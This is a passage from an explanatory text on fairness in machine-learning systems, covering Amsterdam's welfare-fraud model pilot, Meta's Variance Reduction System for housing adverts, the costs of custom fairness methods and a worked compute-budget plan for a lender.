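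The city chose the second row as its fairness measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That measure missed part of the disparity. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 26% of the Dutch ones.

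The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other cases. Before reweighting, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. Afterwards, the rates of wrongful flags were almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

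But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, which the city had not tested for. Debiasing language models can have similar side effects. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had already called for the project to stop. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the reweighting could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

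From June to August 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It had promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register to decide afterwards whether this was a better way of working. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding real errors. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

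Some of that reversal could be due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15.0% of the men and 18.3% of the women (a rate 22% higher), the margin of error on the 3.3-point difference would be ±3.6 points. The even split and the 15% are invented. Lighthouse Reports could not determine why the model did worse. It thinks a higher cut-off would easily have reduced the number of people flagged, but would not have explained or removed the bias against Dutch applicants.

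Reweighting closed the gap the city had targeted in past applications. It could not correct investigators' subjective labels, protect groups the city had not tested, or ensure that new applicants resembled old ones. A more complex method trained on the same labels would have had the same problems.

The project's staff wanted another 12 months, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte, but said this was only an estimate because existing staff had done much of the work. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

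### Meta's custom layer for housing adverts

Meta needed a custom method because the standard ones did not fit its problem. Its advertising system runs an auction each time a user is about to see an advert, rather than approving or refusing people. Small differences in who wins these auctions can add up to an audience that is mostly of one sex or race.

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over housing adverts and settled within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, Meta had to drop a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, build a new system to reduce disparities, and pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law then allowed. Meta denied any wrongdoing in the settlement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022).

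Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result, the Variance Reduction System. For each advert, it compares the people who could have seen it with the people who did:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of views|

The eligible audience consists of the users who match the advertiser's targeting, weighted by how many adverts they normally see. If women make up 50% of it but account for 60% of an advert's views, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%.

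When the variance grows, the system changes the advert's bid for some users:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

Suppose an advertiser bids 4, its advert has a quality score of 1, and a rival advert has a total score of 6. The advertiser's total score is 4 + 1 = 5, so its advert loses. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the total to 7, so the advert wins.

Two trained controllers, one for sex and one for race, decide when to raise or lower the bid. Each receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the direction of the advert's current imbalance, but not the user's sex or race. If their decisions differ, the system takes the more cautious action. Meta measures the imbalance only in batches, adds random noise to protect privacy, and estimates race from surnames and postal codes. The underlying ranking models stay the same, so Timmaraju and colleagues classify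 the system as post-processing. The controllers can work only if the activity summaries contain some information related to sex and race.

In a two-week live test, the system cut the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for estimated race. A simpler version that could only raise bids cut it by 54% and 30%. Simulations had overestimated the full version's reductions, at 92% and 68%.

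The U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets in January 2023 in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, with court oversight until June 27, 2026. The table gives the share of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views that had to stay within each limit.

| Limit on variance | Sex | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures every four months, and Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) says the first review confirmed compliance. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and did not run adverts itself.

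Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran their own tests in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They placed 36 pairs of identical adverts with a budget of $20 each, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advert to switch on Meta's mitigation system. In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the eligible audience from the adverts that used the system, so those adverts may have been further from the target than they appear. The large difference within each pair still suggests that the system works as designed.

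Adverts using the system also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with a hair-product advert that would normally go mostly to Black women, the system levelled down, reducing the number of people reached in both groups. Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but when Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert that way, its racial variance stayed above 10%.

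Some of these weaknesses come from the targets. They count views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. They also give every advert equal weight, however many views it gets. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of all views, so a company could miss the target on the adverts that account for most views and still comply. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did this. They tested a simpler design that splits an advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

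### What a custom method costs

Writing the algorithm is only one part of the work.

| Work | Example |
|---|---|
| Defining the harm | Amsterdam had to choose between several ways of counting wrongful flags |
| Obtaining group labels | Meta estimated race from surnames and postal codes |
| Building | Meta needed a simulator, a model of user activity and two controllers |
| Tuning | Meta compared several bid adjustments and ways of combining the controllers |
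| Validating | Amsterdam's investigators rechecked flagged applications from an 11-month period |
| Legal review | Meta and the government took over six months after the settlement to agree on targets |
| Upkeep | Meta recalculates its summaries of users every day |

Papers seldom report the resources this work takes. Ganesh and colleagues give training times, and De Martino and colleagues measured energy use, but staff time, legal advice and maintenance rarely appear. Amsterdam's estimate of €535,000 is unusual in being public. The paper on Meta's system lists 12 authors and credits seven engineers with equal contributions, which gives some idea of the system's scale.

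A team often cannot reuse a published method, because few come with usable code. Cruz and Hardt included only methods with usable code in their large comparison, and tested just five besides adjusting thresholds. Even when code is available, it may work with only one type of model or assume there are only two groups, so a team should run it on a small sample before planning around it.

AI research agents may reduce the work of designing a new method, because an agent could write a new training objective for a lender and run the experiments. The lender would still have to define the harm, obtain the labels and get legal approval, and each experiment would use as much computing power as before. Agents can also try many more ideas than people can, so the lender should keep its final test data where the agents cannot access it.

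### Two weeks and 200 GPU-hours

Suppose a lender's model is a large neural network that also takes bank statements as input, and one training run takes 40 GPU-hours, meaning 40 hours on one graphics processor. Testing 8 fairness penalties with 3 random seeds each takes 24 runs, or 960 GPU-hours. The lender has two weeks and 200 GPU-hours, enough for five runs.

The lender should start with the method that uses the least computing power and stop as soon as one works. In this plan, "the limits" are the lender's own maximum gap, minimum true positive rate and maximum false positive rate. All the figures are invented.

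| Days | Work | GPU-hours | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Set the limits, measure the gap and run the diagnostic tests | 2 | Stop if the model is within the limits. If the label is wrong or the inputs lack the necessary information, go to day 14 |
| 3–4 | Set group thresholds or recalibrate, if the law allows it | 1 | If the result is within the limits, go to the release checks |
| 5–6 | Train a small correction with 8 settings and 3 seeds, at half an hour each | 12 | The same |
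| 7–8 | Try 8 penalties on a tenth of the training data, at 4 hours each | 32 | If no penalty narrows the gap without breaking another limit, go to day 14 |
| 9–11 | Train the full model with the best penalty and 3 seeds | 120 | Stop after one run if it does no better than the small correction |
| 12–13 | Run the release checks | 3 | Release only if the model passes |
| 14 | Choose between narrower use, human review and delay | 0 | |

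The whole plan uses 170 GPU-hours. The remaining 30 are too few for another full run but would cover a failed job or a repeated test. With four GPUs, the three full runs take 30 hours.

The 8 runs on a tenth of the data use 32 GPU-hours instead of the 320 that full runs would use, but they are risky because a penalty that suits a small dataset may be too strong or too weak for the full one. With one seed each, they can rule out only clearly bad penalties. The full runs then test whether the chosen penalty works on the full dataset.

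A custom method does not fit this schedule. The lender should consider one only if the tests show what is wrong, no standard method addresses it, and the model will be in use long enough to justify months of work.

If nothing passes by day 14, the lender can narrow the model's use. It might release the model only for a type of loan where every group is within the limits, or let it approve applicants but never refuse them.

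Human review can cover the rest, but the lender has to send it the right cases. For the second lender, these are in the low band, which contains all the creditworthy people its model turns away, 60 from group A and 50 from group B. Reviewing borderline cases would achieve nothing because the model already approves the middle band. Reviewing all 500 people in the low band at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours. If staff recognized half of the creditworthy people from each group in that band, the true positive rates would rise from 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.95 and 0.90, halving the gap. Staff can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were, so the lender should also measure their decisions by group.

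The lender should delay using the model if it needs a new label or new data and neither narrowing its use nor adding human review brings every group within the limits. But people still apply for loans in the meantime, and the lender's existing process may treat them less fairly than the new model would. The lender should run the same measurements on that process before deciding how long to wait.
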